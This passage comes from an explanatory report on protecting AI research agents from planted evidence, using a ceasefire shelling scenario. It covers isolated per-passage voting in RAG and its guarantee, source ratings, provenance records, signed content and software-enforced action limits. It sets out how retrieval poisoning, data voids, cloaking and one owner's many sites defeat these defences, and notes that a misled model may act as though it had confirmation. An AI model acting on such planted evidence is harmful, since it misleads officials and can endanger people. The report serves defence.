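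A claim about last night's shelling is also harder to check than a typical test question because it is newer than the model's training data. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found that performance dropped on claims published after that data ended. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) adds that the main tests supply clean and complete evidence. A propagandist who invents an attack can also invent a hospital report to support it, so accuracy on those tests doesn't show how often fabricated evidence would fool a checker.

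A checker that examines every claim can do a good deal of harm by rejecting true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the checker is right 75% of the time, for true and false claims alike, it will reject 75 of the false claims and 225 of the 900 true ones, so three out of four rejections will be mistakes. This is a reason to check only the most important claims, and to show the official a rejected claim with the evidence against it instead of deleting it.

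### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes another defence. The model answers from each retrieved passage, or each small group of passages, separately, and software then combines the answers. Normally the model receives all the passages together, and one planted passage can affect how it interprets the rest.

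To combine short answers, the software discards every "I don't know" and extracts keywords from the rest. It counts each keyword once per answer and gives only the common ones back to the model, which writes the final answer without seeing the passages again. When the model reads the passages one at a time, a planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however persuasive or repetitive it is. For longer answers, another version adds up the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word.

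A simple vote illustrates the principle. Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages about whether shells hit the village. Three are planted and say yes. Of the other seven, five say no and two don't mention the village.

| | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three planted passages | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven honest passages | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The answer is no. It would stay no whatever the three planted passages said, because of a rule that Xiang and colleagues give for votes of this kind:

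the answer is safe if (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up, among honest passages) > number of planted passages

Here the lead is 5 − 0 = 5, which is more than three. If the two undecided honest passages had mistakenly produced yes votes, the lead would be 5 − 2 = 3 and the guarantee would fail, because three planted yes votes could create a 5–5 tie.

In a data void, the same procedure can confirm a false report. If seven of the ten passages are planted and two of the three honest ones produce "no", the false report wins 7–2. The attacker may not need a majority of the passages. If only three are planted and the reported attack never happened, the seven honest passages might all discuss the ceasefire without mentioning the village. Each would produce "I don't know", and the false report would win 3–0.

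Schlichtkrull describes the method as robust unless the attacker has planted every passage, though he adds that the model may still follow the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues set a stricter condition and consider the problem solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone.

Their formal guarantee sets a minimum quality for the final answer to a particular question, given a fixed number of planted passages. It holds whatever the attacker writes, wherever the planted passages rank, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But it doesn't limit how many planted pages a search returns, and the researchers can check whether the honest pages are correct only against a known answer. They can therefore calculate the guarantee for test questions, but not for a new event such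 as last night's shelling. Luo and colleagues add that it covers only one round of retrieval, not the linked rounds of deep research.

On one set of questions, the method answered 71% correctly without an attack and guaranteed a correct answer to 38% under any attack of a given size. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and guaranteed none. The attacks that the researchers tried succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%. The 38% is a much stricter measure because it is a lower limit that covers every possible attack of that size. The tests used models that are now old and focused on cases where one passage in ten was planted.

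The method also requires more model calls, though they can run at the same time, and it can miss connections between passages. For example, the monitors' log might record that sector 4 was quiet, while another page shows that the village is in sector 4, and both are needed to answer the question. Reading passages in pairs might help, but it would leave only five votes, and three planted passages could corrupt three of them.

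Separate reading doesn't make sources independent either. If one propagandist owns three sites, each gets a vote unless the software knows to group them.

### Source ratings and who decides them

An agent can use source ratings to exclude a page or give it less weight before considering its claims. Luo and colleagues describe one method that scores sources by authority, much as search engines rank pages by their links, and another that estimates how easily an outsider could add material to a site. The second seems useful because outsiders can tamper with reputable sites too. Luo and colleagues also cite a study of political questions in Japan and the United States, which found that AI answers often cited sources that outsiders could easily add to.

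Ratings work only if a reliable publisher's pages are reliable, so they fail when somebody else changes a page, as in the experiment with Reddit threads or the unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map. They are easy to apply while the agent is running, but somebody has to produce them and keep them up to date.

Whoever chooses which sources an agent can use has a lot of influence over what it can learn. A developer might buy ratings from a company such as NewsGuard or use a government regulator's blocking list, as TildeOpen's developers did. A ministry could write its own list of approved sources, but might be tempted to leave out its critics. Even careful raters change their minds, as they did about some state media between 2022 and 2025.

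Small and dissident outlets are likely to do badly in credibility checks. An exiled journalist's site may be new, have few links from other sites, use a foreign server and hide its staff's names to protect them. A propaganda site may have the same features, so a rule that uses them to exclude propaganda would also exclude the journalist. Schlichtkrull warns that biased credibility judgments could systematically exclude marginalised voices. He cites research in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible, a bias that may well carry over into fact-checking data.

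A low rating does less damage if it leads the agent to look for confirmation rather than discard the page. The official could still learn that a small local site had reported the shelling, and why to treat the report with caution. Publishing the criteria and letting outlets appeal their ratings would also make mistakes easier to correct.

### Provenance records and signed content

A provenance record tracks the source of each claim as the agent takes notes and writes. For the shelling, it might show that four news sites all copied one anonymous Telegram post. The provenance tagging that Luo and colleagues tested added only about 1% to the text the models processed, but attackers could avoid most of its protection by using two sites.

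A web address alone isn't a sufficient record, because a site can recognise an agent's software and show it a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. The official would then open the citation and find a harmless article. Saving the text that the agent received would at least let her see what it had read, though none of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey specifically examined cloaking against research agents. The record still can't reveal a source that a publisher has hidden, so if a site rewrites the Telegram post without crediting it, the article will look like original reporting.

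Digital signatures can show who published something and whether anyone has changed it since. A publisher uses a secret key to produce a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code still matches the file. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses signatures to attach to images, video and other files a record of where they came from and how they were edited. If the ceasefire monitors signed their log, an agent could detect a doctored copy on another site.

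A digital signature identifies the holder of a key but doesn't show that the content is true. A propagandist can sign an invented report. Someone who takes over a trusted organisation's systems might be able to sign in its name, much as hackers posted from the Associated Press's real account in 2013.

When Rothermel and colleagues rate claims with images, they judge separately whether the image is authentic, whether the claim puts it in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether the claim leaves out something important. A signature helps mainly with the first. A signed date can help with the second, by showing that a photograph said to show last night's shelling is three years old.

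A missing signature is little reason to distrust material, since most people don't sign what they publish. An agent that rejected unsigned material would discard the resident's photograph of the village, which the resident may have posted online anonymously for good reason.

### Comparing the defences

The defences in the table fail in different ways, so combining them can help. But fact-checking, separate reading and provenance records all become weaker when most of the available evidence comes from the attacker. In a data void, phoning the monitors may therefore add more protection than another program that reads the same pages.

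| Defence | What it checks | What it assumes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction detection | Whether a page contains commands | The attack contains an instruction | More text to process | Reworded commands and plain falsehoods |
| CaMeL and other fixed plans | Whether outside text would change the planned steps | The system can plan before it reads | Less freedom to explore | False data inside a permitted step |
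| Fact-checking | Whether other evidence supports a claim | Honest evidence exists and the agent can find it | Time, money and revealing searches | Missing or planted evidence, and false alarms |
| Separate reading | Whether answers from different passages agree | Useful honest passages outnumber planted ones | More model calls and lost connections | Data voids and one owner with many sites |
| Source ratings | The publisher's reputation | Reliable publishers have reliable pages | Upkeep and excluded outlets | Edited pages and biased ratings |
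| Provenance records | Where a claim came from | Enough of its history is visible | Storage and record-keeping | Hidden copying |
| Signed content | Who signed a file and whether it has changed | The signer is trustworthy and the key is safe | Publishers must adopt it | Signed lies and unsigned truths |
| Action limits | Whether a claim has enough support for an action | Somebody can confirm it in time | Delay | Planted confirmation and claims nobody can check |

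### Limits on acting without confirmation

Because automated fact-checking can't guarantee protection, Schlichtkrull advises care in giving agents access to risky actions such as payments. An organisation can also set how much verification each action requires. The agent in the ceasefire example might be free to search, draft a stop order and message the monitors without verification. It might need one credible report to delay the convoy for an hour, and confirmation from the monitors or a second eyewitness source to cancel the trip.

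The software that sends messages should enforce these limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker because it depends on the model following it, and a misled model may act as though it already has confirmation.

The earlier example shows why a short delay can be better than either acting on a doubtful report or ignoring it. The official considered sending the convoy into shelling 20 times as bad as a needless day's delay, and a planted page raised the probability of shelling to 7.5%. Counting a needless day as 1, the expected losses are

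send at once: 0.075 × 20 = 1.5

hold for a day: 0.925 × 1 = 0.925

Suppose that waiting an hour for the monitors to reply adds 0.05 to the loss and settles the question. The expected loss then falls to 0.05. Even if the monitors reply only half the time, and the official holds the convoy when they don't, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.925, or about 0.51.

An attacker can respond by choosing a claim that nobody can check before the deadline. If the ministry holds the convoy until someone disproves the report, the attacker could stop it indefinitely by publishing one new page a day. Sending the convoy unless someone confirms the report could get the drivers killed when the bombardment is real and the village has no monitors. The ministry has to choose the default in advance, based on which mistake it considers worse and how often it expects false reports.
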